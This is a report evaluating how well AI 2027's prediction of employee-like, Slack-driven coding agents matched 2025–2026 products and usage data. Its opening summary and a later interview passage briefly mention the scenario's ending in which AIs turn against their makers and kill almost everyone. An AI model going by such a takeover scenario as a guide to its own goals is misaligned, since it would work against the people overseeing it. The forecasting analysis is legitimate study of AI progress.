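# How closely the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 matched AI 2027's prediction of employee-like coding agents

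## What AI 2027 predicted about coding agents, and how to mark it

*AI 2027* is a scenario about how artificial intelligence might develop between 2025 and about 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025, and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, runs the work. Its dated chapters start in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, then uses its agents to speed up its own AI research. During 2027, that research produces better agents, which speed it up further, until OpenBrain has systems that outdo people at every intellectual task. In one ending, the companies race on and the AIs kill almost everyone; in the other, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

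Coding agents are central to AI 2027's scenario. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes agents improving gradually through 2025 and 2026, followed in 2027 by coding agents good enough to give AI research a substantial boost. The scenario's predictions about coding agents in 2025 are therefore the first step in this progression that anyone could check against events.

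*AI 2027* began with the period up to mid-2025. Its authors then asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached the end. They discarded the draft and started again several times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The web edition gives predictive accuracy as their goal, and they hope readers will be able to evaluate, years later, who was right. They rate the chapters up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because those chapters mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In November 2025 they added a note to correct a common misreading, explaining that at publication they considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later. The story therefore runs faster than they on balance expected,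 and a delay of some months in one prediction would not have surprised them.

### The passage on coding agents

In its "Mid 2025" chapter, subtitled "Stumbling Agents", AI 2027 first describes general assistants that can order a burrito or add up a spreadsheet but that few people use. It then describes more specialised coding and research agents, which are "beginning to transform their professions" with little public attention. It contrasts the AIs of 2024, which could turn "simple requests into working code", with those of 2025, which "function more like employees". Coding AIs in particular "increasingly look like autonomous agents rather than mere assistants", "taking instructions via Slack or Teams" (workplace chat programs) and "making substantial code changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or even days".

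AI 2027 then describes the agents' drawbacks. They look good in theory and in hand-picked examples but are "in practice unreliable", and social media fills up with stories of comically botched tasks. AI 2027 also says that "the best performance costs hundreds of dollars a month". Even so, "many companies find ways to fit AI agents into their workflows". These claims cover every agent in the chapter, including those that order burritos, so a fair check of the coding prediction has to test them against coding agents alone.

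The footnotes are more specific than the text. At the words about hours and days the authors explain that coding agents "will move towards functioning like Devin". Devin is a coding agent from the start-up Cognition, which sells it as an AI software engineer: a customer hands it a task, it works on a remote machine, and it comes back with finished code for review. (The same footnote has the passage's only number for ability, a forecast of 85% on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the best mid-2025 score turned out to be 74.5%.)

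AI 2027 gave two examples of prices at the time of writing, $200 a month for OpenAI's Pro plan and $500 a month for Devin. Only the $500 is strictly the price of a coding agent, because the Pro plan was a general ChatGPT subscription. AI 2027 also said that the most advanced systems kept getting more expensive, while the price of any fixed level of ability fell by a factor of about 50 a year, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch. "Hundreds of dollars a month" therefore describes the top of the market, and a $20 plan for a weaker agent does not contradict it.

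AI 2027 cited Glean, a workplace search tool, as a sign that business software would get more autonomous agents of its own.

Slack comes up again in AI 2027's chapter for late 2025. OpenBrain is by then building a model called Agent-1 and retrains it often to patch its weaknesses. One example of a patch is a curriculum "to train it to use Slack", so that the model fits better into company workflows. This is compatible with the mid-2025 passage, in which agents already take instructions through Slack, if taking a task from a chat message and behaving like a colleague in the chat are separate skills. Connecting software can pass a task to the agent, but to behave like a colleague the agent has to follow several conversations, know whom to ask, and post an update when somebody needs one. The mid-2025 passage requires only that agents receive tasks through Slack.

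### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own produces text and nothing else. A coding agent wraps the model in a second program, which developers often call a harness. The harness shows the model the contents of files and the output of commands, and it carries out the commands that the model writes in reply. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a billing page that shows customers in Japan the wrong date. The work goes roughly like this:

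1. The agent reads. The harness sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a view of the project. The model answers with a search command, the harness runs it and returns the results, and after a few such exchanges the model has in front of it the function that formats dates.
2. It edits. The model writes new lines to replace the faulty ones, and the harness saves them to the file.
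3. It runs the code, to see whether the program still starts.
4. It tests. Most serious projects come with automated tests, small programs that check whether the main code behaves as it should. The agent runs them, and it may write a new one for the Japanese date.
5. It repeats. A failed test comes back to the model as a few lines of error text, and the model tries another edit. The loop ends when the model sends a closing message in place of a further command, or when it reaches a limit on time or money.
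6. It opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a short description. A person usually reads it, and then merges it into the main code, asks for corrections or turns it down.

With a coding assistant, a person does most of this. The developer finds the function, asks for a suggestion, pastes or accepts it, runs the tests and decides what to try next, while the software does little more than help with the edit. The difference between an assistant and an agent is therefore one of degree, measured by how many turns of the loop go by before a person steps in. A developer who approves every command is using an agent as an assistant, so the same product can be either.

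Where the loop runs matters for the scenario's picture of an employee. A local agent works on the developer's own machine, usually in a terminal or code editor, with the developer nearby to answer its questions. A cloud agent copies the project to a remote machine and works there, which leaves the developer free to do something else. Workplace chat suits cloud agents best. Somebody mentions the agent in a Slack thread, the connecting software sends the thread to a remote machine, and the agent later replies in the thread with a link to a pull request. The loop is the same wherever the request is made, so whether an agent can be used through Slack doesn't show how autonomous it is.

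Much of the evidence about the prediction concerns five tools. One of them, Cursor, was recently renamed Grok Build. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026), published on the trade site DevOps.com, reports the new name alongside a rebuilt agent architecture and agents that run in parallel.

| Tool | Maker | First release | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
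| Devin | Cognition | March 2024 for selected users; on general sale from December 2024 | Cloud |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | February 2025 as a preview; general release in May 2025 | Local at first; a cloud version followed in October 2025 |
| Codex | OpenAI | April 2025 as a local tool; cloud agent in May 2025 | Local and cloud |
| Cursor (Grok Build since 30 November 2026) | Anysphere, later SpaceX | 2023 as a code editor; an agent inside the editor from late 2024 | Local; cloud agents from 2025 |
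| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | GitHub, which Microsoft owns | May 2025 as a preview | Cloud |

Any judgment of whether AI 2027 foresaw coding agents has to start from the fact that several already existed when it came out. Devin, Claude Code and Cursor's agent were all available in some form, and Codex and the Copilot agent arrived within the next seven weeks.

### Six claims to check

The passage contains six claims about coding agents that can each be true or false independently. AI 2027 gives no threshold for any of them, so the table proposes one for each, staying as close as possible to the original wording.

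| Claim | The authors' words | What would bear it out | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions through chat | "via Slack or Teams" | Developers at many firms regularly give agents work from a chat program | The connections exist, but nearly all work starts in a terminal, an editor or a web page |
| Substantial changes made alone | "on their own" | Agents take a feature or a many-file fix from request to pull request with no step-by-step direction | People steer most steps, or the agents get only small repairs |
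| Hours or days saved | "sometimes saving hours or even days" | Repeated cases in which total human time, review included, falls by hours | The savings appear in users' impressions but not when somebody times the work |
| Unreliable in practice | "in practice unreliable" | Agents fail often enough that a sensible team checks what they produce | Teams can merge the work unread and come to no harm |
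| Hundreds of dollars a month | "costs hundreds of dollars a month" | The best performance costs one heavy user between $200 and $999 a month | It costs tens of dollars, or thousands |
| Many companies finding a use | "many companies find ways" | Companies in a range of industries use agents in ordinary work | Use stays within AI companies and a few start-ups |

AI 2027 qualifies some of its claims with words that make them easier to meet. Because the claim about hours and days includes "sometimes", a steady supply of real cases is enough to meet it, even if the average task gets no faster. "Many companies" could mean a few thousand firms, which would still be a tiny share of all firms. "Increasingly" requires only an increase, however small. The claim about chat has no such qualifier, which makes it the easiest of the six to get wrong.

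The claims also differ in whether they predict change. AI 2027 predicted that agents would stay unreliable and expensive for a while, as they already were in April 2025, and its price footnote lists prices from that time. It predicted change in chat, autonomy, time saved and company use. If one of those changes doesn't happen, progress has been slower than in the scenario, but if agents turn out more reliable than predicted, progress has been faster. Marking the reliability and autonomy claims "not true" and counting both as misses would hide that the two marks mean nearly opposite things.

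### Dates, baseline and marks

The prediction's deadline is unclear. AI 2027 divides 2025 and 2026 into early, mid and late parts, which makes mid-2025 the months from May to August, but the sentence about employees begins "In 2025", without specifying a part of the year. A strict reading sets the deadline at the end of August 2025, and a more generous one at the end of December. The generous reading is fairer for a passage full of words like "increasingly" and "beginning", though cases where a claim passes in December but would have failed in August are worth recording. This report uses the end of 2026 as a third checkpoint, to separate predictions that came true late from those that did not come true, but its evidence runs only to the first days of December 2026.

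The next choice is between an existence test, which counts a claim as true if the thing happened at all by the date, and a prevalence test, which counts it as true only if the thing was common by then. The result for this passage depends almost entirely on which test is used. In December 2024, four months before AI 2027 was published, Cognition put Devin on general sale at $500 a month. Devin could take instructions through Slack and make changes on its own. Under the existence test, the passage's claims about Slack, autonomy and price were therefore already true, so they would not count as predictions.

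The authors clearly knew this, since they cite both Devin and its price. In their footnote, they predict that coding agents in general will move towards the way Devin already worked. The prediction is therefore about how widely this way of working spreads, and the prevalence test is the right one. It should measure change from 3 April 2025, when one start-up was selling an agent that worked in Slack. For the claim to come true, other makers had to offer the same thing and a good number of developers had to use it.

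The existence test is still useful as a minimum requirement. If a feature did not exist anywhere by the end of 2025, the claim that it was common fails under any definition of "common". Enthusiasts and marketing departments also tend to apply this test, without saying so, when they answer a question about how people work with a link to a product launch.

Four marks cover the outcomes:

- True on time: the claim held, as something common, by 31 December 2025.
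- True late: it became common only during 2026.
- Partly true: by the end of 2026 some of the claim held and some did not, or it held only for a narrow group, such as engineers at AI companies.
- Not true: it did not hold by the end of 2026.

Suppose four makers had connected their agents to Slack by October 2025, hardly anybody used the connections that winter, and a large minority of developers used them by the summer of 2026. The prediction would have passed the existence test before publication. Under the prevalence test, its mark would be "true late", or "partly true" if almost all of those developers worked at the companies that make the agents.

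"True late" cannot apply to the claims that agents would remain unreliable and expensive. Both had to hold during 2025, and evidence from 2026 can only show how long they lasted. An improvement in 2026 would not count against these claims, because AI 2027 also predicted that OpenBrain's early-2026 model would be more reliable.

### How the authors marked themselves

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published their own assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which graded quantitative and qualitative predictions separately. For the quantitative predictions, they estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means reality kept up and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. If the scenario has a quantity rising from 10 to 20 over a year and it rises only to 15, the pace is about 0.5. Their overall estimate was roughly 0.65. At that pace,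 the nine months from April to December 2025 brought about six months of the scenario's progress, so the world at the end of the year was about where the scenario had placed it in late September.

The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so counting every prediction equally gives those seven almost half the weight. That method produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged within categories first and then across them, because they think computing power is less central to the pace of AI than its share of the list implies. Their combined figure was between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians. Progress in the length of coding tasks that agents could finish was close to the predicted pace on one version of the authors' model and well behind on another. The authors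 also found an error in the graph they had originally shared.

Apart from its benchmark forecast, the coding passage is qualitative, and none of these percentages measures its accuracy. Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed the scenario's qualitative predictions by commenting on each block of text, and found most of them on pace. They judged the sentences about employees, Slack and hours saved "fairly accurate". They thought people were using agents with increasing autonomy and that the spirit of the prediction was right, but they did not think there had been especially heavy use in Slack or Teams. They judged the sentences on unreliability, expense and company use "broadly accurate", and added that coding agents were possibly slightly more reliable than they had expected.

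This marking is thin, with specific verdicts on only three of the six claims. The verdict is unfavourable on chat and favourable on autonomy, with a small correction in the agents' favour on reliability. Time saved, price and company use get only the general approval. The only evidence on the page for the coding sentences is a September 2025 statement about Claude Code's revenue and growth in use. That is good evidence that people wanted the product, but it doesn't show whether they let it work alone, since a tool can sell well to developers who watch every step.

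Lifland and Kokotajlo did not weigh a relevant trial when they marked "sometimes saving hours or even days", and this omission is harder to excuse. The randomised trial, by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that experienced developers took longer over their tasks when they were allowed early-2025 AI tools. This does not refute the claim, because developers can be slower on average and still finish some tasks much faster, and the trial tested tools from the start of the year. But it bears directly on the claim, and they mentioned it only further down, in a list of things to watch in 2026, in connection with forecasts of research speed.

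Lifland has since explained how the authors meant details like the Slack one, which bears on how much it should count. In a podcast interview with Filan (2026), *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he described the scenario as being "as plausible as possible" for the amount of detail it contains. On the main points (the timeline, whether AIs turn against their makers, and how far governments get involved), the authors tried to write what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in particulars they knew were individually improbable. Lifland's example was the specific goal the AIs end up with in the story, which the authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He also said that Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging.

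All this supports reading "Slack or Teams" as an illustration, meant to help readers picture handing work to a machine as they would to a colleague. But there are also reasons to read it literally. AI 2027 mentions Slack twice, the second time in a footnote about training, and it modelled its agents on a product that people could instruct through Slack. The chat program is also a large part of what makes the comparison with an employee vivid, since office workers take requests through chat rather than in a terminal window. People who mark a prediction by its spirit tend to decide afterwards that whichever details came true were the ones that mattered. It is safer to mark the chat claim separately, even if that means marking it as a failure, and to give it less weight than the claim about autonomy.

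Lifland and Kokotajlo were not always lenient in marking themselves. They put the lower average in the headline, published their figures in a spreadsheet, and volunteered the weakness on Slack. They also have a practical reason to be honest, because they use the results to adjust their next forecasts. But they had chosen loose words in 2025, and in 2026 they were deciding what those words had meant and which evidence counted. Their reputation as forecasters was also at stake, because the scenario's introduction cites Kokotajlo's earlier predictions as a reason to take this one seriously.

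Other forecasters have the same problem. The annual State of AI Report (2026) contains predictions graded by its own editors, who ask readers to treat "partials with appropriate suspicion". Verdicts such as "fairly accurate" and "broadly accurate" are also partials. The editors write every prediction around a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and never edit the wording afterwards, precautions that were not open to Lifland and Kokotajlo. Even so, of the ten forecasts they graded in 2026, five were partials, two were hits and three were misses.

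### Later and outside gradings

The authors have reviewed their record since February, but have not reassessed these sentences. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than give it up. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Lifland attributed a similar shift partly to "coding agents impressing in the real world". That suggests the authors rated the agents more highly in April than in February, when they acknowledged at most a slight surprise about reliability.

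*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, regraded the scenario and put overall progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. This range is not directly comparable with the old 65%, because it leaves out a number of older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts. Those forecasts contained the only number in the coding passage, which was a miss. There may have been good reason to drop predictions whose dates had passed, but a reader who sees only the two figures would attribute the whole rise to actual AI progress. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up of AI research by AI was five months ahead of the scenario, if a new METR estimate for Anthropic was right. That calculation is about the pace of research at one company in late 2026, so it cannot establish how ordinary developers worked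 in 2025.

The most systematic outside check of the scenario is the *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which a consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the authors has kept for about a year. In April 2026 it sorted 53 predictions into six levels: 14 confirmed, 3 ahead, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. The first three levels hold 27 predictions, which is 51% of the total and 61% of the 44 that could be tested. The consultant found that most of the capability predictions were running behind, while predictions about security and government were often early. The "emerging" level, which holds a quarter of the predictions, calls for caution because it can describe anything that has begun to happen, making it a milder form of the existence test. The April summary gives no separate verdict on the coding passage. The tracker is also not wholly independent, because the consultant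 calibrates its levels partly against the authors' own grading.

An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, late "by weeks, not months". It relied on a benchmark of general computer use, so it is better evidence for a generous reading of the date than for any claim about programmers. FutureSearch's forecasters contributed to the scenario's original estimates and were more cautious than its authors. After one year, FutureSearch found many parallels between the scenario and real events. Its reviewer admitted that a story's accuracy is hard to evaluate, because there was no way to measure how many details were right or how close they came.

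The passage on mid-2025 was a fairly safe forecast. It was made in April about that summer, and some of the products it described were already on sale, so there was little room for a large error in either direction. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, goes through the scenario chapter by chapter and disputes much of it, but its whole comment on mid-2025 is "Full agreement." The researcher was not a sceptic, and shared many of the authors' expectations. Most of the risk in the forecast lay in the details. The authors later marked down one of these, the chat program, in half a sentence that gave no count of users, messages or tasks.

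## Checking whether developers gave agents work through Slack and Teams

The makers of coding agents announce when their agents become available in chat programs, and a handful of companies publish how many pull requests their agents produce, but hardly any publish how much of that work began in chat. That leaves three kinds of evidence. Launch dates are easy to check, but they show only when developers could first assign work from Slack or Teams, not how much they did so. The share of a company's code that comes from an agent in its chat program is much closer to what AI 2027 predicted, but companies tend to publish it only when they are proud of it. Engineers' accounts of where they start their work help to interpret both.

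### From a chat message to a pull request

Anthropic connected Claude Code to Slack on 8 December 2025, as a research preview. Anthropic's *Claude Code and Slack* sets out what happens to a request, and the faulty billing page from the previous section can serve as the example:

1. Somebody tags the agent. A support worker has reported in a Slack channel that customers in Japan see the wrong date, two engineers have added details, and one of them tags @Claude and asks for a fix.
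2. Claude reads the message and decides whether it is a coding task. If it is, a new Claude Code session starts automatically. The engineer can also tell Claude to treat a request as coding.
3. Claude gathers context from recent messages in the thread and the channel, so that nobody has to write the bug report out again.
4. It uses that context to choose a repository, the store that holds one project's code. It can only choose among repositories that the engineer has already connected to the cloud version of Claude Code.
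5. The agent goes through its usual loop on a remote machine.
6. Claude posts status updates in the thread as it goes.
7. When it has finished, it posts a link to the full session, where the engineer can review the changes, and another link that opens a pull request.

Chat adds steps 2 to 4. A developer at a terminal has already opened the right project and writes the instruction for the agent. In Slack, the software has to work out the project and the instruction from messages that people wrote to each other, and it can get either wrong. In *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag*, Todorova (2026) describes a marketing case in which an employee asked Claude to turn a Slack thread of more than 15 messages into a short document, then noticed that a truncated version of the thread had skewed the framing. She pasted in the missing context, and the document went through four versions in 45 minutes.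 A bug fix based on a truncated discussion could go wrong in the same way.

To use the preview, a company also had to install the Claude app in Slack, and each developer needed an account with access to the cloud version of Claude Code, which was then only two months old. A developer who had used Claude Code in a terminal all year could not tag it in Slack until both requirements were met.

### When each agent arrived in chat

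| Date | Agent or product | Chat program | What became possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Devin | Slack | Customers hand Devin a task in a message |
| Mid-2025 | Cursor | Slack | A mention starts a cloud agent |
| October 2025 | Codex | Slack | A mention starts a cloud task |
| Autumn 2025 | GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Slack and Teams | A mention leads to a pull request on GitHub |
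| 8 December 2025 | Claude Code | Slack | A mention starts a cloud session |
| 23 June 2026 | Claude Tag | Slack | A whole channel shares one agent |
| 20 August 2026 | Slack Code | Slack | An agent opens a separate channel for each project |
| 7 December 2026 | Grok Build, formerly Cursor | Slack and Teams | Several people steer the same running agent |

The dates before December 2025 are approximate, but the order is clear enough to use. By the strict deadline of August 2025, two of the five main tools took work from Slack. The other three added the connection in the last three months of the year, so all five had it in time for the prevalence test. Claude Code's had been open for just over three weeks when 2025 ended, and few developers can have formed a habit of using it by then.

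The products of 2026 mostly change who can take part. Cursor's *Multiplayer Agents Everywhere you Work*, the changelog entry for Grok Build, describes agents that anyone on the team can redirect mid-run from the thread. Previously, a second person's message would have interrupted the work. When an agent needs permission, it asks the relevant person in the thread and tells the channel what it is waiting for. The entry covers Slack, Teams, GitHub, and the project trackers Linear and Jira.

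### What Claude Tag added

Claude Tag replaced Anthropic's earlier Slack app, including the route to Claude Code described above. A request still begins with a tag and can still end in a pull request, but Claude Tag differs from the earlier app in four ways.

One difference is that everyone in a channel now shares a single Claude, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), so one person can pick up a task where another left it. Previously, each session belonged to the developer who started it.

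The agent also has its own credentials. It begins with no access to a company's systems, and administrators then decide which repositories, databases and tools it can reach from which channel. Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*, the product's documentation, explains that by default anyone in the Slack workspace can tag it in a channel, with or without a Claude account, and the company pays by usage. A salesperson who has never connected a repository can therefore report a bug and get a draft pull request back. (Grok Build handles this differently. Its shared agents run under an account that the team owns, but they open pull requests in the name of whoever is steering, and that person's access rights apply.)

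Claude Tag also has a memory for each channel. In Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, gives the example of a team that wants Claude Tag to investigate outages but not warnings. Someone types that instruction once, and it then applies to everyone in the channel.

The fourth addition is that the agent schedules its own follow-up. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave an example in an interview for Anthropic's *Office Hours*. Cherny asks Claude Tag to run an experiment on a product. It writes the code and gets the pull request merged, then sets itself a reminder to check the next day that users are split evenly between the versions. Perhaps two weeks later, it opens another pull request to ship the winning version. Cherny only makes the request and approves the pull request.

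Memory and scheduling make chat use harder to count. Wu's other example is an instruction to watch a channel for bug reports, open a pull request for each one and tag the engineer who last worked on that code. If 200 reports arrive over the next few months, that one instruction will produce 200 pull requests. AI 2027's wording easily covers all of them, since they came about through Slack, but they reflect only one decision by a developer to type a request into Slack rather than a terminal.

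### Anthropic's 65%

The most quoted figure for chat use comes from Anthropic, and it exists in at least four versions:

- The announcement of Claude Tag gives 65% as the share of "our product team's code" that the internal version creates.
- Wu told Willison that it "lands" 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. Asked whether that meant all of Anthropic, Wu said that it was only this team.
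- An invitation to a July webinar from Anthropic (2026) has Claude opening roughly 65% of "our pull requests", with no mention of a team.
- Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*, reports for Fortune, citing Wu, that it approves and incorporates 65% of the code changes that the product team submits.

The announcement is the most reliable source, and it gives the figure only for the product team. Wu's answer to Willison confirms this, so the webinar's version is too broad. Fortune's version describes Claude Tag as reviewing other people's code, which is a different job. Fortune probably misunderstood "lands", which developers use to mean getting a change merged.

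It is less clear whether the 65% refers to lines of code or pull requests. The word "code" suggests lines, but pull requests are more likely, since Wu used them in answer to a direct question. The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests, of which Claude Tag wrote 65 at 20 lines each and developers working in Claude Code produced 35 at 200 lines each. Claude Tag would then have written 65% of the pull requests but about 16% of the lines. These sizes are invented, but Claude Tag's pull requests are plausibly smaller, because Wu also said that Claude Code was still the best place for the most complex tasks.

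On any of these readings, most of the product team's pull requests in mid-2026 came from an agent that people reach through Slack. That is well beyond anything AI 2027 described for 2025, but it is the result for one team, at the company that makes the agent, using an internal version that may differ from the one on sale. According to the webinar invitation, Anthropic had by then "run on @Claude in Slack for the past year", which puts the start in mid-2025. If so, one company was working roughly as AI 2027 had predicted, at the time it had predicted. Anthropic has not published the agent's share of the team's pull requests for that first summer.

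### Slack's figure for its own channels

Slack (2026) announced Slack Code to developers on 20 August. When somebody tags an agent about a larger piece of work, the agent opens a separate "code channel" and carries the earlier conversation over to it. *Slack Code puts Claude and ChatGPT in the same channel* (Constantin, 2026) describes the channel's tabs for the conversation, the plan, code changes and a live preview. The channel archives itself when the task ends. At launch, Slack Code worked with agents from Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub and the web-hosting company Vercel, with OpenAI's ChatGPT to follow.

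Steigman and Bowman (2026) wrote in *Slack Code*, a post on the company's blog, that over 70% of code channels open and close within a single day, "from idea to merged PR". The product went on general release the day the post was published, so the channels they counted must have come from earlier use. The figure almost certainly refers to channels that Slack's own engineers opened. It follows a passage about those engineers, and UC Today, a trade site on workplace communications, interpreted it the same way.

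On that reading, the 70% measures how fast work moves once it is in a code channel, and it is little evidence of how common chat-based coding is. Steigman and Bowman do not give the number of channels, so 70% could mean 35 out of 50 or 7,000 out of 10,000. Their sentence also joins two events that can happen separately, because a channel can close after a day when somebody abandons the idea. The engineers may also have picked quick jobs. The one engineer in the post uses side conversations for bug reports and small visual tweaks that people used to file and forget, which a competent agent ought to finish in a day. To show that developers had moved to chat, Slack would have to publish what share of its pull requests start there.

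### Agents that companies built for themselves

Some of the better evidence comes from companies that use coding agents heavily but don't sell them. Several have built their own agents, usually by connecting another company's model to their code, tests and internal tools.

The payments company Stripe has agents called minions. Stripe's *Minions*, by the engineer Alistair Gray, describes a typical run that starts with a Slack message and ends with a pull request that has passed the automated tests, with no human involvement in between. Engineers start minions most often from Slack, but they can also use a command line, a web page or other internal software. For example, a ticket about an unreliable test has a button that assigns the problem to a minion. Stripe was merging over 1,000 minion-written pull requests a week, all reviewed by people, and the second part of Stripe's *Minions* updated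 the figure to over 1,300.

Stripe's minions fit the prediction better than any other published case outside the AI companies. In Stripe's *Developer keynote*, Michelle Bu, who runs developer experience, said that AI coding assistants had helped to create over 57,000 pull requests in March 2026. At 1,000 to 1,300 a week, minions would have contributed about 4,400 to 5,800 that month. This is between 7% and 10% of the AI-assisted total, depending on the weekly rate and on whether the 57,000 already includes them. The percentage is only a rough guide to how much work started in Slack. It is too low because the minion figure covers only merged pull requests while the larger figure covers all those created, and too high because some minions start outside Slack. Even so, something like nine in ten AI-assisted pull requests probably started outside Slack, at a company where starting an agent from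 Slack is routine.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, has an in-house coding agent called Inspect. The developer news site InfoQ (2026) reported in January that Inspect accounted for about 30% of merged pull requests in the company's main repositories. Linear's later customer story, *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs*, puts the share at 75%. *Inside Ramp's software factory*, a compilation of published accounts by the software vendor Port, dates the 75% to May 2026 and gives 60% for January. InfoQ's 30% probably dates from soon after Inspect's relaunch in November.

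It would be a mistake to treat the 75% as a figure for chat. People can start Inspect from a web page, a browser extension or Slack, and Ramp has not published how the work divides among them. Two of its engineering staff gave a partial answer in Anthropic's interview series. Austin Ray mentioned the web page first and then said that a lot of people start things from Slack. Rahul Sengottuvelu, the chief technology officer, added that automations now start more Inspect sessions than people do, some on a schedule and some when an outside system triggers them. People typing in Slack therefore start fewer than half of all sessions, and perhaps far fewer. (Many sessions only gather information, so the share of pull requests could be different.)

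Ray also said that use of Inspect spread through Ramp mainly when engineers joined colleagues' Slack threads and tagged the agent to help with a problem, which showed the colleagues that this was possible. A count of sessions would miss this effect, and terminal sessions can't spread use in the same way because colleagues don't see them.

Spotify's agent, Honk, started with code changes that were too complicated for the company's scripts. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) explains that those scripts, run by a system called Fleet Management, made simple changes across the whole codebase and had been producing around half of the company's pull requests since mid-2024. In March 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported from a conference that Honk had reached 1,000 merged pull requests every 10 days. Those pull requests came from code migrations, in which one engineer can start a change that covers hundreds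 of teams' software, so the total is very weak evidence of how often developers gave Honk work through chat.

Slack came later. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* describes engineers who mention Honk in the middle of a conversation and get a pull request back. In Spotify's *Let's Talk Agentic Development*, Niklas Gustavsson calls this "a very typical user interaction these days". Gustavsson is in a position to know, so his remark is good evidence that the habit exists at Spotify. He gives no count, though, and quoting him beside the 1,000 pull requests would wrongly suggest that they came from Slack messages.

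### Why terminals and editors came first

Most of these developers already used Slack in early 2025, but handing agents work through it started slowly, partly because the agents needed close supervision. Wu told Willison that when Claude Code came out in February 2025, she read every permission request carefully and often refused, asking whether it had checked a particular file. A developer can do that in a terminal, where each request appears at once and takes a keystroke to answer. In a Slack channel, the same requests would go to everyone, and the agent would have to wait whenever the person who had tagged it was in a meeting. Handing over work by chat only makes sense once an agent can produce a reviewable result with few interruptions. Anthropic now has an "auto mode" that removes most of the permission prompts, and Willison reports that the company believes this made Claude Tag possible.

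The other obstacle was setting up the remote machine. A local agent can use the code, passwords, test database and half-finished changes already on the developer's laptop, but a cloud agent starts with none of these, and recreating them is a serious project for a large company. Stripe could do it quickly because, unlike most companies, it had already built remote machines for its human engineers. These machines start within 10 seconds with the company's code loaded and have no connection to live systems or the internet. Sengottuvelu now runs most sessions in the background, but still works locally for close debugging and for tasks that need more services than the remote machine offers.

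Chat has advantages for other kinds of work. The bug report and screenshots are often already in the thread. An engineer on call can hand off five small problems in five messages and review the results later. People who don't write code can also take part. In *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026), a Cognition executive said that the sales team reports many of the company's bugs in Slack, where someone technical then assigns them to Devin. The executive also said that cloud agents are easier than local ones to audit and to give to everybody.

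However, ordinary threads are a poor place for long jobs. Slack says it built code channels because its engineers found that complicated agent work made threads cramped and noisy. *Salesforce introduces Slack Code to bring agentic team coding into the open* (Dotson, 2026) reports, after an interview with Slack's head of marketing, that engineers will still need terminals and editors for hard coding work even with these channels. Since even a company selling chat-based coding expects this, a large share of development work seems likely to stay in terminals and editors for some time.

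### How far these numbers apply to other companies

Anthropic, Cognition and Slack all profit if developers give agents work through chat, and each chose which number to release. The numbers may still be accurate, but staff at these companies get new features first, can ask the people who built them for help, and are expected to use their employer's products. Anthropic tests features on employees and releases those they keep using, so high use inside the company is partly a result of how it chooses what to release. The share at an insurance company that installed Claude Tag in July would probably be well below 65%.

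Stripe, Ramp and Spotify have less to gain from any particular number, so their evidence deserves more weight, but they are unusual companies. Stripe has over three million automated tests to catch an agent's mistakes, and Port counts five or six people who own Ramp's Inspect and more than 150 who have contributed to it. All three companies also compete for engineers and like to look advanced, and some of the evidence on Ramp and Spotify comes from events and customer stories that their suppliers produced. Companies whose staff tried the Slack connection and stopped using it would have little reason to write about it.

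A much broader sample gives a rough upper limit on the share of pull requests that began in chat. Greptile, a company that reviews code with AI, analysed millions of pull requests from 65,000 organisations. According to the summary in Datadog's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's*, detectable agent-written pull requests rose from under 1% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026. Cloud agents usually leave their name on what they produce, so the 27.6% should include most pull requests that began in chat, along with many that began in a terminal, on a web page or in a ticket. For the typical organisation in the sample, the share from chat was therefore probably well below a quarter in the spring of 2026. In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out, it must have been close to zero.

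### The marks for Slack and for Teams

For 2025, the claim about Slack fails the prevalence test. The connections existed by December, but most were only weeks old, and the only sign of regular use at any scale comes from companies that made coding agents or were building their own. This fits the authors' impression that use in Slack or Teams had not been especially heavy.

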